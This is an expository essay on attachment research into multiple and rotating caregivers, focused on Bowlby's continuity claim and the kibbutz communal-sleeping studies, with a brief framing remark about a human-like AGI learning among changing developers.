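# Child-rearing by rotating or collective caregivers: effects on social development, and what they suggest for a human-like AGI

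## What continuous care is and how its effects are measured

In collective or rotating child-rearing, several adults share the care of young children or replace one another over time, rather than one or two parents staying throughout. Examples include the communal children's houses of the Israeli kibbutzim (cooperative villages), orphanages whose staff work in shifts, and foraging bands in which many people hold the same baby. Researchers have studied such arrangements largely to learn whether a child needs one lasting caregiver or only good care from someone. The answer matters for day care, fostering and adoption. It also bears on a more speculative case, an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with human-like social drives, which would learn its social habits among changing teams of developers and users.

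### Bowlby's claim and its rivals

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby gave the best-known account of continuous care. In 1950 the World Health Organization asked him to advise on the mental health of homeless children. As Bowlby later recalled, he stated in his 1951 report that an infant needs a "warm, intimate and continuous relationship with his mother (or permanent mother-substitute)". He thought mother love was as important to mental health as vitamins and proteins are to the body. *Maternal Deprivation Reassessed* (Rutter, 1972) contrasts this claim with the sharply different conclusion of a 1968 review of the same field. Bowlby's popular book on the subject was stricter still. According to the summary in The Therapeutic Care Journal, *‘Child Care and the Growth of Love’ by John Bowlby*, a child separated from his mother suffers "partial deprivation" however well someone else looks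 after him.

In *The Multiple Caretaker Paradox*, Van IJzendoorn, Sagi and Lambermon (1992) reconstruct two arguments from Bowlby's writings for why continuity matters even when a substitute caregiver is kind and competent. The first is that a caregiver and a baby have to get to know each other, which they can do only in a stable relationship with regularly recurring interactions. Bowlby turned this into a "law of continuity": the more stable and predictable the regime, the more secure the child. Second, Bowlby believed that children under three cannot keep in mind that an absent caregiver remains available, so they feel confident of her only while she is there. On this view, the effects of separations add up, and "the safest dose is therefore a zero dose".

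These premises lead easily to monotropy, the view that an infant forms only one attachment that matters, usually to the mother, but Bowlby's own position softened. His *Attachment and Loss* (1969) gives the standard definition, by which a child is attached to someone if he is strongly disposed to seek out that particular person, especially when frightened, tired or ill. This definition does not limit the child to one such person, and van IJzendoorn and colleagues attribute to the later Bowlby a hierarchy of attachments, in which a principal figure comes first and others serve as a secure base when she is away. The Open University's *Attachment in the early years* calls it a common misapprehension that he thought a single attachment was the only good arrangement.

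His critics accepted much of his reasoning but disputed his conclusion. In most families nobody is permanently available, because there are other children to look after and a living to earn. If what frightens an infant is having no attachment figure at hand, then the law of continuity requires only that *some* attachment figure always be there, and the father or a familiar nurse may fill that role when the mother is away. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues considered two further models alongside monotropy and hierarchy. Under independence, a child has several equally important attachments, and each affects the part of life the child shares with that adult. The tie to a nursery worker shapes behaviour in the nursery, and the tie to a father shapes behaviour at home. Under integration, the ties work as a network, and a good one can make up for a bad one. The models differ on which early relationships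 predict a child's later behaviour, and researchers need a way to grade relationships to test them.

### The Strange Situation

The usual instrument is the Strange Situation, which the developmental psychologist Mary Ainsworth devised about five decades ago for infants of roughly twelve to eighteen months. It takes about 20 minutes in an unfamiliar room with toys, and it raises the stress on the infant by degrees:

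1. An observer shows the caregiver and infant into the room and leaves.
2. The caregiver sits by while the infant explores.
3. A stranger comes in, sits quietly, talks with the caregiver and then approaches the infant.
4. The caregiver leaves the infant with the stranger.
5. The caregiver returns and the stranger slips out.
6. The caregiver leaves again, and the infant is alone.
7. The stranger comes back and tries to comfort the infant.
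8. The caregiver returns for the second reunion.

After the introduction, each episode lasts about three minutes, and the experimenters cut a separation short if the infant becomes very upset. Trained coders then rate the video for how strongly the infant seeks, maintains, resists or avoids closeness, giving most weight to the reunions. A secure infant may cry hard when the caregiver leaves, but on reunion takes comfort from her and goes back to playing. An avoidant infant ignores her, and a resistant infant wants to be picked up but cannot be soothed. Mary Main and her colleagues later added a fourth category, disorganized, for infants whose strategy seems to break down briefly into conflicted, apprehensive or disoriented behaviour toward the caregiver. Research has linked this pattern to caregivers who are frightening or frightened. But in *Practitioner Review*, a review by 47 attachment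 researchers and clinicians, Opie, Waters and colleagues (2026) warn against treating it as proof of maltreatment, because poverty, family stress and a parent's mental illness can also lead to it.

An attachment classification describes an infant's relationship with one particular caregiver. The same infant can be secure with her mother and avoidant with her father, and researchers have repeatedly found such mismatches.

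How many infants are secure depends on the number of categories. Under the older three-way scheme most studies found 65 to 70 percent, according to van IJzendoorn (1994), in *Attachment in context*. *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* (2023), a meta-analysis of 20,720 pairs of infants and parents, has 51.6 percent secure, 14.7 percent avoidant, 10.2 percent resistant and 23.5 percent disorganized. Part of the drop is bookkeeping, because coders now commonly count an infant as insecure who shows a disorganized pattern on top of a secure one, and part may come from the many high-risk families in the pool. Secure was the commonest class in all eight countries of an earlier meta-analysis from 1988, which Simply Psychology's *Van Ijzendoorn & Kroonenberg* summarises. Samples from the same country differed about one and a half times as much as countries did from one another, so a fair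 comparison group has to come from close by. (Infants from kibbutzim with communal sleeping fell below the norm, and what the test measures in their case is disputed.)

### What infant security predicts

Early attachment security predicts later social and emotional development less strongly than its fame suggests. In meta-analyses from the past fifteen years, its correlation is .19 with later social competence with other children, −.15 with aggression and rule-breaking, and −.07 with anxiety and low mood. A correlation of .19 corresponds to under 4 percent of the variation in social competence among children. If half of all infants were secure and half of all children became socially skilled, this correlation would mean that about 60 in every 100 secure infants became skilled, compared with 40 in every 100 insecure ones.

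Even these figures may be too high. The typical study behind them had about 50 children, and small studies with weak results often go unpublished. Nivison, Caldo and colleagues (2023), in *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure*, therefore used two large American cohorts and publicly registered their analyses before running them. The Minnesota cohort was 220 children whose mothers had sought free prenatal care. Among them, security correlated .20 with teachers' ratings of social competence. In a national cohort of 1,191 children, the correlations with social competence ranged from .06 to .09, depending on who rated the children. Nearly all the links with social and emotional outcomes shrank once the researchers adjusted for the child's sex and ethnicity, the mother's education and the family's means. The strongest link in Minnesota was with school achievement (.34), which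 some attachment theorists had not expected security to predict.

There are two reasons not to conclude from this that early care matters little. First, one brief test of a one-year-old is a noisy measurement. When Nivison and colleagues combined three assessments made between 15 and 36 months in the national cohort, the correlations with teachers' and mothers' ratings of social competence rose to .23 and .22. Second, observers' scores of how sensitively the mother responded to her child had stronger correlations, at .29 with teacher-rated social competence in both cohorts and .47 with achievement. That comparison was preliminary, lacked the demographic controls, and used observers' scores from four occasions per mother, but it suggests that responsive care predicts these outcomes better than the infant's classification does.

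The second point matters more for children in collective care. The infants in these cohorts came to the laboratory with their own mothers, so differences in security among them are differences in the quality of a tie that nearly all of them had. We cannot infer from them what happens to a child who has no lasting tie to anyone. Opie and colleagues make the same distinction between insecurity and diagnosed attachment disorders. They find insecurity in roughly half of children and do not regard it as an illness, whereas the disorders are rare and occur mainly in children who have lived in institutions.

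### One tie or several

The tie to the mother may predict so little partly because a child's other ties matter too. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues tested this with 80 Dutch infants from two-earner families and 86 infants from kibbutzim. Each infant went through the Strange Situation three times, with mother, father and a professional caregiver. On most measures, the relationship with the professional caregiver looked like a real attachment: few infants were unclassifiable, avoidance was no more common than with parents, and in the Dutch sample the caregivers of secure infants were more sensitive than those of insecure infants. The researchers then compared each child's number of secure ties with the child's development two years later in the Netherlands, or at age five in Israel.

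In the Israeli sample, security with the mother alone predicted none of the later measures. Security with both parents together predicted five of them, and the number of secure ties across the parents and the professional caregiver predicted eight, including IQ, empathy and independence in kindergarten. The Dutch results leaned the same way but were much weaker. These findings count against monotropy and almost as much against hierarchy. The study rightly leaves open the choice between independence and integration, since the samples were small and a sum of three tests is likely to predict better than one test whether or not the child's mind combines the three relationships. Both systems routinely moved children on to new staff, so the professional caregivers from infancy were gone by the follow-up, but the children's earlier ties to them still carried information about the children four years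 later.

*Configurations of mother-child and father-child attachment* (Dagan, Schuengel and colleagues, 2021) later tested the question for parents on a larger scale, pooling raw data on 1,097 children from nine studies. The researchers expected each secure attachment to help and the one with the mother to help most. Children secure with both parents showed slightly less anxiety and low mood than children secure with only one, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but children secure with neither were no worse off than those secure with one. Aggression was higher among children who were disorganized with both parents, which suggests that one workable relationship may be enough to limit it. There was no detectable difference in either outcome according to which parent the good relationship was with. The data were good enough to rule out all but a trivial difference for anxiety and low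 mood, but not for aggression.

All of these children lived in intact two-parent families, so the result does not carry over directly to nurseries with rotating staff. Still, it fits a shift among attachment researchers, who have largely dropped the idea that a child needs a single caregiver but still hold that caregivers should be lasting. Opie and colleagues list among their core propositions that most children grow up in a network of attachments, that the tie to the mother is in itself no more important than the tie to the father, and that care should be continuous and responsive.

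### Four features of care

"Lasting" is easily confused with other things. Bowlby's law already runs two of them together, since a regime can be stable, with the same people year after year, and still be unpredictable because those people enforce different rules. It helps to keep four features apart:

- **Number of caregivers:** how many people look after the child over a given stretch of time. Whether there is a ceiling on how many of them an infant can become attached to is an open question.
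- **Continuity:** how long the same individuals go on caring for the child. Its opposite is turnover.
- **Responsiveness:** how promptly and fittingly whoever is present answers the child's signals.
- **Agreement:** how far the caregivers reward, forbid and expect the same things.

Two hypothetical nurseries each have six caregivers and the same number of infants. In the first, the same six caregivers stay for years. They pick up a crying baby within a minute or so, and they have agreed on how to handle thumb-sucking, thrown food and refusal to sleep. In the second, each caregiver leaves after six months and a stranger takes over. Staff feed and change the babies on a fixed schedule, regardless of who is crying. When a toddler throws his spoon, one caregiver laughs, another scolds him, and a third takes the plate away. An inspector would count six caregivers at either nursery on any given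 day, but by the age of three, a child in the first has known six caregivers and a child in the second has known 36.

If children in the second nursery turn out more clingy or aggressive, the number of caregivers can't explain the difference, because both nurseries have the same number. Turnover might not be the cause either, because the second nursery also has slow responses and conflicting rules. These features don't always occur together. A nursery might have affectionate, attentive staff who all leave within the year, or devoted, long-serving staff who disagree about the rules.

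### Separating the features from poverty, neglect and selection

Real comparisons are worse than the invented one, because the children differ too. They usually enter an institution because a parent has died or fallen ill, the family cannot feed them, or the authorities have removed them from a violent home. *The first 20,000 strange situation procedures* shows more disorganized attachment among children adopted from foster or institutional care, but these children may have been through hunger, neglect and the loss of their parents as well as a succession of caregivers. Selection continues after they arrive. Foster families may choose the easier children, which leaves the harder ones behind and makes the institution look more harmful than it is.

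Even among children who lived at home, in the Minnesota cohort, Nivison and colleagues attributed 39 percent of the link between security and teacher-rated social competence to four demographic measures. Researchers can adjust only for the background factors they have measured, and in an orphanage study most of a child's early history may be unmeasured.

A natural experiment avoids part of the problem. An event or policy change alters the care of one group of children but not that of a similar group, for reasons that have little to do with the individual child. Van IJzendoorn treats the kibbutz as a natural experiment, since some communities moved their children's beds from the communal house to the parents' home while others did not, and daytime care stayed much the same in both. His group also checked that the infants' temperament, the mothers' anxiety about separation, mother-infant play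 and the quality of the children's houses were comparable. Such a comparison almost entirely rules out poverty and neglect as explanations. The communities that changed first may still have differed in some way nobody recorded. A historical change also rarely affects only one feature of care. Moving the beds, for example, changed both who was there at night and how well that person could respond.

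Randomization addresses the problem of unrecorded differences, because chance decides which children get which care. Studies that coach parents to respond more sensitively come close to varying responsiveness alone, since the child keeps the same parent. *Attachment-Based Parenting Interventions and Evidence of Changes in Toddler Attachment Patterns* cites two meta-analyses of such programmes, with average gains in attachment security of 0.17 and 0.20 standard deviations. These gains are small, but coaching can change a parent's behaviour only to a limited extent. Randomly assigning children in an institution to move to foster families would change their care much more, and would show whether the move helped. It would not show why, because the children would have fewer, longer-lasting and probably more responsive caregivers all at once. To isolate continuity, researchers would have to randomly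 select some of a group of otherwise identical nurseries and replace their staff every few months, which would be very hard to justify to the infants' parents.

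## Kibbutz infants who slept in communal houses

In the 1980s, when infants slept in a communal house on some kibbutzim and at home on others, psychologists from Haifa and Leiden used this natural experiment to compare the two groups. They found a large difference in how many infants were securely attached to their mothers. However, the study included only 48 infants, and the usual explanation for the difference is less certain than the difference itself.

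### Why kibbutzim raised children together

The founders of the first kibbutzim, at the start of the twentieth century, were young socialists and Zionists from Eastern Europe. They wanted to get away from the patriarchal family of the shtetl, the small Jewish town, where wives depended on their husbands for money and parents had absolute authority over children. According to *"Children of the Dream" Revisited*, a review of seventy years of kibbutz child care by Aviezer, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994), the founders expected collective child-rearing to free women to work on equal terms with men, make fathers nurturing rather than authoritarian, and bring up people who put the group before themselves. They also had practical reasons, because the settlements were remote and poor. The children slept in the only brick building and never went hungry, while the adults lived in tents on rationed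 food.

Kibbutz educators also drew on psychoanalysis. They reasoned that if conflicts with parents damage a child, it is safer to give the child two emotional centres, the parents' home and the children's house, so that the second can make up for the parents' failings. They also thought that sleeping in the children's house would spare children from seeing their parents have sex and from the rivalries of the Oedipus complex.

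Until the 1940s, kibbutzim ran the children's house like a hospital. Two or three hospital-trained metaplot (Hebrew for caregivers; singular metapelet) looked after 12 to 18 children. They fed babies by the clock, kept the rooms close to sterile and restricted parents' visits. Their main aim was to keep babies alive in places far from a doctor, and they largely succeeded. After the Second World War, the writings of Bowlby and others on maternal deprivation reached the kibbutzim, and the rules loosened. Mothers fed on demand, maternity leave grew from six weeks to three or four months, and groups shrank to four to seven children. From the early 1960s, mothers made a daily visit that members jokingly called the "love hour". Until the 1970s, newborns still moved into the infants' house straight from hospital.

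The attachment studies that tested Bowlby's ideas date from the 1980s, after those ideas had already led kibbutzim to soften the system. Babies in the 1930s had a much harsher regime.

### A day and a night in the infants' house

*Ecological Constraints for Intergenerational Transmission of Attachment* (Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1997) describes the routine of that later period. The mother looked after the baby at home for about three months. When she went back to work part-time, she took the baby to the infants' house, which normally had six infants and two metaplot, and came back during the day to do nearly all the feeding. As she worked longer hours in the second half of the baby's first year, the metaplot took over more of the care. By the second year, they looked after the child for about nine hours a day, six days a week. The child was at home with both parents from four until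 eight in the evening. Kibbutz fathers tended to spend more time with their infants than fathers in town.

The routines diverged at eight o'clock, when parents in a communal-sleeping kibbutz took their child back to the infants' house and put it to bed in a room with two or three others. A parent or caregiver stayed until the night watch came on duty. In a home-sleeping kibbutz, the child stayed at its parents' home.

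Two women at a time kept the night watch over every child under 12 in the kibbutz. They sat in a central place, usually the infants' house, listened to the other houses over intercoms and made rounds. Each pair served for a week, and each woman's turn came about every six months, so some 50 women shared the job. Aviezer and colleagues note that in most cases these women were not complete strangers to the children, since a kibbutz had only 400 to 900 members. Still, a woman on duty for one week could hardly learn what a particular baby wanted when it cried, and she might be in another building at the time.

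Many cultures share the care of infants during the day, but kibbutzim were unusual in also having them sleep away from their parents. Aviezer and colleagues cite a survey of 183 societies that found no other system that did this.

The metaplot changed less often than the watchwomen, but many of them left too. Gerson and Nathan surveyed every caregiver in the kibbutz movement in 1969 and found that 25 to 33 percent left the job each year. At that rate, about half the houses with two metaplot would lose at least one within a year. The share for infants was probably lower, because turnover was lowest in infant groups and highest in toddler groups. Children also changed metaplot by design, when they moved to a toddler group of 10 to 12 in the middle of their second year and to a nursery class at around three. A metapelet who changed jobs might still live a few doors away, and Aviezer and colleagues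 think the closeness of the community may have given children some sense of continuity.

Kibbutz infants had a few attentive caregivers during the day, who stayed for months or years. Infants who slept in communal houses also had many caregivers at night, who changed every week and were slow to respond. The attachment studies did not measure how much parents, metaplot and watchwomen agreed about what a child should be allowed to do.

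### First signs of a difference

*Security of Infant-Mother, -Father, and -Metapelet Attachments among Kibbutz-Reared Israeli Children* (Sagi, Lamb and colleagues, 1985) was the first study to apply the full Strange Situation classification to kibbutz infants. The researchers tested communally sleeping infants aged 11 to 14 months with the mother, the father and the metapelet on separate occasions. According to a summary by Aviezer and colleagues, 59 percent of 85 infants were secure with their mothers, 67 percent with their fathers and 53 percent with their metaplot. The comparison group was 36 Israeli infants who attended day care in the city and slept at home, and 75 percent of them were secure with their mothers. In both groups, an unusually large share of the insecure infants were resistant.

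The 16-point gap between kibbutz and city could be due to chance. With 85 infants in one group and 36 in the other, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −2 to 34 points. A city also differs from a kibbutz in many ways besides where its infants sleep. But the result made Sagi and his colleagues suspect communal sleeping, and they could test that suspicion within the kibbutz movement.

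### The comparison of 48 infants

In *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, Sagi, van IJzendoorn and colleagues (1994) approached 50 infants' houses to recruit one randomly chosen infant from each. Two families dropped out, leaving 23 infants from houses with communal sleeping and 25 from houses whose infants slept at home. All were between 14 and 22 months old and from intact families. The researchers included communal-sleeping kibbutzim only if they still followed the custom strictly and had not yet voted to change it.

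The researchers could not choose which infants slept at home and which slept in the infants' house, so they tried to show that the groups were otherwise alike. Mothers answered questions about their age, education, work, anxiety over separation and opinion of the infants' house, and about the infant's temperament, illnesses and previous separations. The researchers also filmed each mother for about ten minutes as she taught her child a playful task that was slightly too hard for the child. Observers visited the infants' houses and scored how the metaplot (caregivers) behaved at play, meals and bedtime. The groups matched on nearly everything, except that mothers of home sleepers had gone away without the child more often (1.3 times on average since birth, against 0.5) and for more days in total (4.5 against 1.7).

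Three of the researchers rated the Strange Situation films without knowing where each infant slept. They agreed on 82 percent of the three-way classifications. The results were as follows:

| Classification with mother | Communal sleeping (23 infants) | Home sleeping (25 infants) |
|---|---|---|
| **Three categories** | | |
| Secure | 11 (48%) | 20 (80%) |
| Avoidant | 0 | 0 |
| Resistant | 12 (52%) | 5 (20%) |
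| **Four categories** | | |
| Secure | 6 (26%) | 15 (60%) |
| Avoidant | 0 | 0 |
| Resistant | 7 (30%) | 2 (8%) |
| Disorganized | 10 (44%) | 8 (32%) |

The raters classified 48 percent of the 23 communal infants and 80 percent of the 25 comparison infants as secure. The difference is 32 percentage points, with a standard error of about 13 points and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 58 points, so the data are compatible with a modest effect or a very large one. If the raters had called two of the twelve resistant communal infants secure, the p-value would have risen from .02 to .08, above the usual threshold. However, when raters do not know which group an infant belongs to, their mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller rather than create a false one.

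Including the earlier sample narrows the range. Of the 85 communal infants from 1985 and the 23 from 1994, about 56 percent were secure, compared with 77 percent of the 25 home sleepers and 36 city infants. The gap is about 21 points, with an interval from 6 to 35. This is only a rough check, because nobody matched the city infants to the kibbutz infants, but it suggests that the true effect is more likely to be below 32 points than above.

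Adding the disorganized category lowers the share of secure infants by about the same amount in both groups and leaves the gap between them at 34 percentage points. The groups differ mainly in resistance, which was 30 percent among communal sleepers and 8 percent among home sleepers. Disorganization was high in both groups. Even among home sleepers it was 32 percent, compared with 23.5 percent in the worldwide pool of infants. Sagi and colleagues wondered whether the strains on Israeli families might be responsible, but thought it too early to say. They also suspected that something in Israeli life generally made insecure infants resistant rather than avoidant, because the same pattern appeared in the towns. Communal sleeping can therefore explain, at most, why resistant infants were more common in kibbutzim with communal sleeping than in those where infants slept at home.

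### Why suspicion fell on the nights

Infants in both groups spent more than 40 hours a week in the infants' house from the age of three or four months, with similar metaplot and similar care. If long hours of shared care weakened infants' attachment to their mothers, the home sleepers should have been affected too, yet 80 percent of them were securely attached. Sagi and colleagues therefore looked for the cause of the difference between the groups in their nighttime arrangements.

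Attachment theory traces resistant attachment to unpredictable care. When a mother responds only sometimes, her baby clings and complains to keep her attention. Sagi and colleagues suggest that communal sleeping made even a sensitive mother inconsistent from the baby's point of view, because she was responsive in the afternoon but absent at night. The infants in the communal group cried about ten times a week at night, or about 260 times over half a year, and these bouts were spread among about 50 women. Many babies that age are wary of unfamiliar adults, so the woman who came might well have made matters worse.

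They also had to explain why these separations should matter when hospital stays, which also separate babies from their mothers at night, seem to do little lasting harm to attachment. They answered that parents treat a hospital stay as an emergency, sleeping on the ward if they can and giving the baby extra attention afterwards. In a communal kibbutz every child slept away from their parents every night, so even sensitive parents had no reason to think they should make up for it.

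The case for ruling out daytime care as the cause of insecurity is convincing, but it applies only to good daytime care. Kibbutz infants had one adult to every three children, and Aviezer and colleagues cite an assessment that rated kibbutz care the best in Israel. Sagi et al. later found that Israeli infants in day-care centres were more often insecure with their mothers than infants looked after by mothers, relatives or paid minders, even after adjusting for characteristics of the family and child. They attributed this to poor care and too many infants per caregiver. The finding is hard to reconcile with the 1985 result for the city infants, 75 percent of whom were secure. But it fits the view that shared daytime care is safe for infants only when the caregivers have time to respond to them.

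The evidence that separation at night harmed attachment is weaker. Fathers were just as absent at night as mothers, yet 67 percent of communal sleepers were secure with their fathers, a normal rate. Metaplot also went home at night, and 53 percent of infants were secure with them. That is about what researchers found for professional caregivers in the Netherlands (57 percent) and the United States (51 percent), where infants slept at home. If an adult's absence at night makes a baby less secure with that adult, these relationships should have suffered too. Perhaps babies expect comfort at night from their mothers in particular, but that expectation would need explaining, since most of these infants had not spent a night with their mothers since they were about three months old. The gap between 59 percent secure with mothers and 67 percent with fathers could also easily be noise in a sample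 of 85.

Even if the nights were responsible, the comparison doesn't show whether the cause was caregiver turnover or slow responses, because children who slept at home experienced neither. Studying a kibbutz where the infants' own metapelet slept in the next room would have separated the effect of slow responses from that of the mother's absence, but the researchers had no such group.

### How alike the two kinds of kibbutz were

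Each kibbutz decided where its children slept, so the comparison is not skewed by anxious parents choosing home sleeping for their own children. Sagi and colleagues also argue that kibbutzim that switched to home sleeping early were no more devoted to their children than those that switched late. All the communal-sleeping kibbutzim in the sample voted for home sleeping between eight months and two years after the observations ended, and many had delayed only because they could not afford to enlarge the parents' flats.

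But this defence implies that the communal kibbutzim may have been poorer, and the researchers don't list wealth among the things they compared. It also means that many communal parents were living with a practice their community was about to give up, and doubts about the practice might have affected how they handled the nightly parting. This is somewhat less of a concern because the mothers' questionnaires showed no reliable difference between the groups in their opinion of the infants' house or their anxiety about separation.

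Aviezer and colleagues concede other differences between communal and home sleeping. Until the mid-1980s, the more firmly socialist kibbutz movements tended to keep the communal houses. When children moved home, the metapelet lost influence, and both parents and caregivers became more permissive. Nobody measured the effects of these changes separately from the effect of where the children slept. In the daytime observations, metaplot in the two groups behaved similarly toward infants, so a large difference in daytime upbringing is unlikely at that age. However, a ten-minute play session and a few visits to the infants' house could easily miss a small one.

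The only mismatch the researchers found between the groups was that mothers of home sleepers went away more often. Their infants may therefore have been used to separations and taken the Strange Situation more calmly. To test this explanation, Sagi and colleagues compared two statistical models of the 48 infants. In the first, sleeping arrangements affected attachment only through the number of separations. In the second, they also had a direct effect. Only the second model fitted well, and separations had no detectable link with security in either group. Being used to separations therefore does not explain the results, at least for separations of the kind that mothers reported.

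### What the Strange Situation measured there

The Strange Situation works by frightening a baby a little. If kibbutz babies found it far more frightening than other babies did, the test would measure something else in them, or measure the same thing on a different scale. Sagi, Lamb and Gardner raised this possibility themselves in *Relations between strange situation behavior and stranger sociability among infants* (1986). Before testing each of 86 kibbutz infants, they recorded how the infant reacted to unfamiliar men and women. They had to cut many of the test sessions short. The infants in the shortened sessions were usually the least friendly to strangers, and raters usually classed them as resistant or placed them in a clingy subgroup of the secure class. The researchers concluded that fear of strangers may sometimes produce these classifications, whereas the standard interpretation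 attributes the fear to insecure attachment.

In 1994 Sagi and colleagues defended the procedure's validity. They cited the 1986 results, because a measure of attachment ought to correlate with behaviour toward strangers. But the two would correlate whichever caused the other. They also cited the finding that infants' security with the metapelet predicted their later development. That is better evidence for the test, but the disputed classifications are of attachment to the mother, and those predicted nothing. Finally, they pointed to meta-analyses that supported the test's use across cultures. *Primary Appraisal of the Strange Situation* takes up the same concern in several countries, including Israel, and proposes a closer look at how infants behave before anyone has left the room, since the test is harder for a baby who is already alarmed by then.

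Fear of strangers cannot easily explain the difference between the two kinds of kibbutz. Home sleepers also lived in small villages where they knew everybody, and they went through the same procedure in a similar room, yet 80 percent were secure. Fear could still explain the difference if communal sleeping itself made infants more afraid, which is possible. In the Strange Situation, the mother leaves and a woman the baby hardly knows comes in, which is close to what happened to communal sleepers every evening. Those who protested furiously may have learned to expect a long night without their mother when this happened.

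On that reading, the test detected a real effect of nights in the communal house, but resistance need not mean the same thing in an infant who sleeps there as in one whose mother is unpredictable all day. Sagi and colleagues partly accept this. The groups behaved alike in the play session, and the researchers grant that mother and child may be "perfectly happy playing with each other" when nothing is wrong. They argue that only stress reveals the problem. That may be right, but it leaves the Strange Situation as the only evidence of harm to the relationship with the mother.

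Sleep studies provide evidence that does not depend on the test. Aviezer and colleagues describe two that used actigraphs, movement sensors from which researchers can tell when a child is asleep. In one, by Ophir-Cohen and colleagues, children who slept at home had longer unbroken stretches of sleep than children in communal houses. In the other, Epstein recorded kibbutz children between one and six years old while they still slept communally, and again a year later, after they had moved home. They slept poorly in the communal house, but at home they slept about as efficiently as children from ordinary families, even though nobody had yet extended the flats, which were overcrowded. Following the same children rules out differences between communities as an explanation, but the children were also a year older the second time, and some improvement might have come with age. Poor sleep also does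 not by itself show insecure attachment, because a room with three or four toddlers in it is noisy whoever is on watch. Still, the studies support the simpler claim that children slept badly in the communal houses.

### Mothers who were secure and infants who were not

If communal nights overrode what a mother did by day, her own character should have mattered less in those kibbutzim. Sagi and colleagues tested this in 1997 by giving 45 of the 48 mothers the Adult Attachment Interview, which asks people about their childhood relationships and grades how openly and coherently they talk about them. A mother who can discuss good and bad memories freely counts as secure. In 18 earlier studies covering 854 families, a parent's grade matched the infant's security about 75 percent of the time.

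Infants' attachment classifications matched their mothers' in 19 of 25 pairs (76 percent) among home sleepers and 8 of 20 (40 percent) among communal sleepers. Mothers were about equally likely to be secure in both groups (72 and 65 percent), so a difference in the mothers' security can't explain the difference in their infants' security.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast a little. When most mothers and most infants are secure, many pairs match by chance. Given the numbers in each class, chance would produce about 63 percent agreement among the home sleepers and 52 percent among the communal sleepers. Actual agreement was about 13 points above chance for the home sleepers and 12 points below it for the communal sleepers. With only 20 communal pairs, that shortfall indicates no visible relationship rather than a negative one.

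Among infants of secure mothers, 16 of 18 who slept at home were secure, compared with 6 of 13 who slept communally. Among infants of insecure mothers, 4 of 7 who slept at home were secure, compared with 5 of 7 who slept communally. The communal group's deficit therefore lay entirely among children whose mothers should have been best at giving security. This is roughly what one would expect if communal nights prevented these mothers from passing it on. If the nights had simply added a further risk to whatever the mother contributed, the communally sleeping infants of insecure mothers should have done worst.

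The numbers are tiny, and Sagi and colleagues were more cautious about them than in 1994. They had predicted that inconsistent care would systematically make the infants of secure mothers insecure. Instead, the pattern looked random, and secure mothers had about equal numbers of secure and insecure infants. They wrote that the data "do not confirm this interpretation". *Emotional Availability and Attachment Representations in Kibbutz Infants and Their Mothers* (Aviezer, Sagi and colleagues, 1999) reports a similar result with a different measure, a rating of how well mother and infant respond to each other's feelings. Across both groups, secure infants and secure mothers had better ratings, but these links did not seem to hold under communal sleeping. The two results are not independent, since both come from the same set of families, but they suggest that communal sleeping weakened the connection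 between the mother's qualities and the infant's attachment to her.

### What predicted behaviour in kindergarten

The loosened connection may help to explain a result that seems at first to show that mothers mattered less than the metapelet. Oppenheim, Sagi and Lamb's *Infant-Adult Attachments on the Kibbutz and Their Relation to Socioemotional Development* (1988) followed up 59 of the children from the 1985 study at age five. Children who had been secure with the metapelet in infancy were more empathic, purposeful, independent, dominant and eager to achieve than those who had been resistant with her. Security with the mother or father predicted none of these traits.

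The children's metaplot and kindergarten teachers supplied many of the descriptions. All the measures concerned behaviour in the children's house, and nobody looked at how the same children behaved at home. Oppenheim and his colleagues acknowledge that a tie formed in the children's house therefore had an advantage in predicting behaviour there. The women who gave the descriptions were at least not the metaplot who had cared for the children as infants.

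These were also the Israeli children whose number of secure ties predicted their later development better than security with the mother did. To check whether bright children were just doing better at everything, van IJzendoorn and colleagues adjusted for IQ, and the links with social behaviour remained. But they also pointed out that every child in the sample had slept communally, which may have made the network matter more than usual. The 1997 results are consistent with this. If an infant's classification with the mother partly reflected the night watch, it carried less information about the mother, and there is little reason to expect it to predict the child's later development. The kindergarten findings therefore show that a metapelet can matter a good deal to a child, but they are poor evidence that mothers generally matter less than metaplot do. *An individual participant data (IPD)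 meta-analysis on the attachment network* (Dagan, Bernard and colleagues, 2020) still described the joint influence of a child's early attachments as unsettled.

*Attachments in a multiple-caregiver and multiple-infant environment* (1995) compared pairs of infants in the care of the same metapelet. The two infants tended to form the same kind of bond with her, as one would expect if her way of caring for children shaped it. But this held only in kibbutzim where infants slept at home, and only for infants who kept the same metapelet beyond their first year. This hints that, at least here, continuity matters separately from the quality of care, because a caregiver's manner seems to take time to affect the bond.

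### The end of communal sleeping

Parents and educators voiced doubts about communal sleeping as early as the 1950s, and a few kibbutzim had never adopted it. The movement to bring children home grew in the 1960s and 1970s, as kibbutzim became rich enough to build larger flats and younger members cared less about the founders' ideology. It sped up in the 1980s, even though the economy had worsened and many kibbutzim had to borrow heavily to pay for construction.

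Women led the campaign for children to sleep at home. Communal child care was supposed to free women to do the same work as men, but they ended up with a narrow choice of jobs and kept the main responsibility for children. Many, frustrated with work, put their energy into motherhood. Most metaplot (the communal caregivers) also supported home sleeping. After the change, most parents were content with it, including many who had opposed it, but women took less part in community life than before.

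*Balancing the family and the collective in raising children* (Aviezer, Sagi and Van Ijzendoorn, 2002) argues that communal sleeping was "predestined" to end because it went against the attachment needs of most parents and children. Parents clearly preferred to have their children sleep at home, which is itself evidence that the arrangement was hard on parents. But "predestined" is too strong, because the practice lasted for more than half a century and several generations of parents had the votes to stop it. It ended when members could afford bigger flats and no longer believed in the reasons for housing children separately. By 1994 only three of about 260 kibbutzim still had their children sleep in communal houses, and within a few years none did.

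## Kibbutz children as peers, pupils and adults

Kibbutz children changed caregivers but stayed with the same age group. Children who had slept in neighbouring cots went on to eat, play and study together. They lived in communal quarters until they left for military service (PRI 2013, reporting on the documentary *Children of the Sun*). According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, these children managed so well despite spending most of the day and all night away from their parents because the age group took the place of the family. The essay's reason is that only the age group remained stable over the years.

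Children raised communally therefore had moderate turnover among their caregivers but very little among their peers. The attachment studies measured only the children's ties to adults, so they could not show whether lasting ties to other children made up for the changes in caregivers.

### Toddlers who grew up together

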